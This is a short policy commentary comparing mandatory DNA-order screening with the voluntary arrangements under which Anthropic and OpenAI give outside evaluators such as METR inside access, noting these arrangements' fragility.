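Checks on DNA orders outlasted the slump in synthetic biology because drug companies and universities kept buying DNA. The American government strengthened the checks on the same day that AI shares first fell sharply. The closest equivalent in AI is Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies, which two companies have started to carry out. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its own staff's. It said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In mid-November, after the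 first large fall in AI shares, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These arrangements are voluntary, as DNA screening was for its first sixteen years, and they depend on evaluators who need donations and on companies that may have to cut costs. A company that dropped its evaluators would damage its reputation, but no law would stop customers from buying its products. From October 2027, a DNA supplier that stops screening will lose every buyer who uses federal research money.
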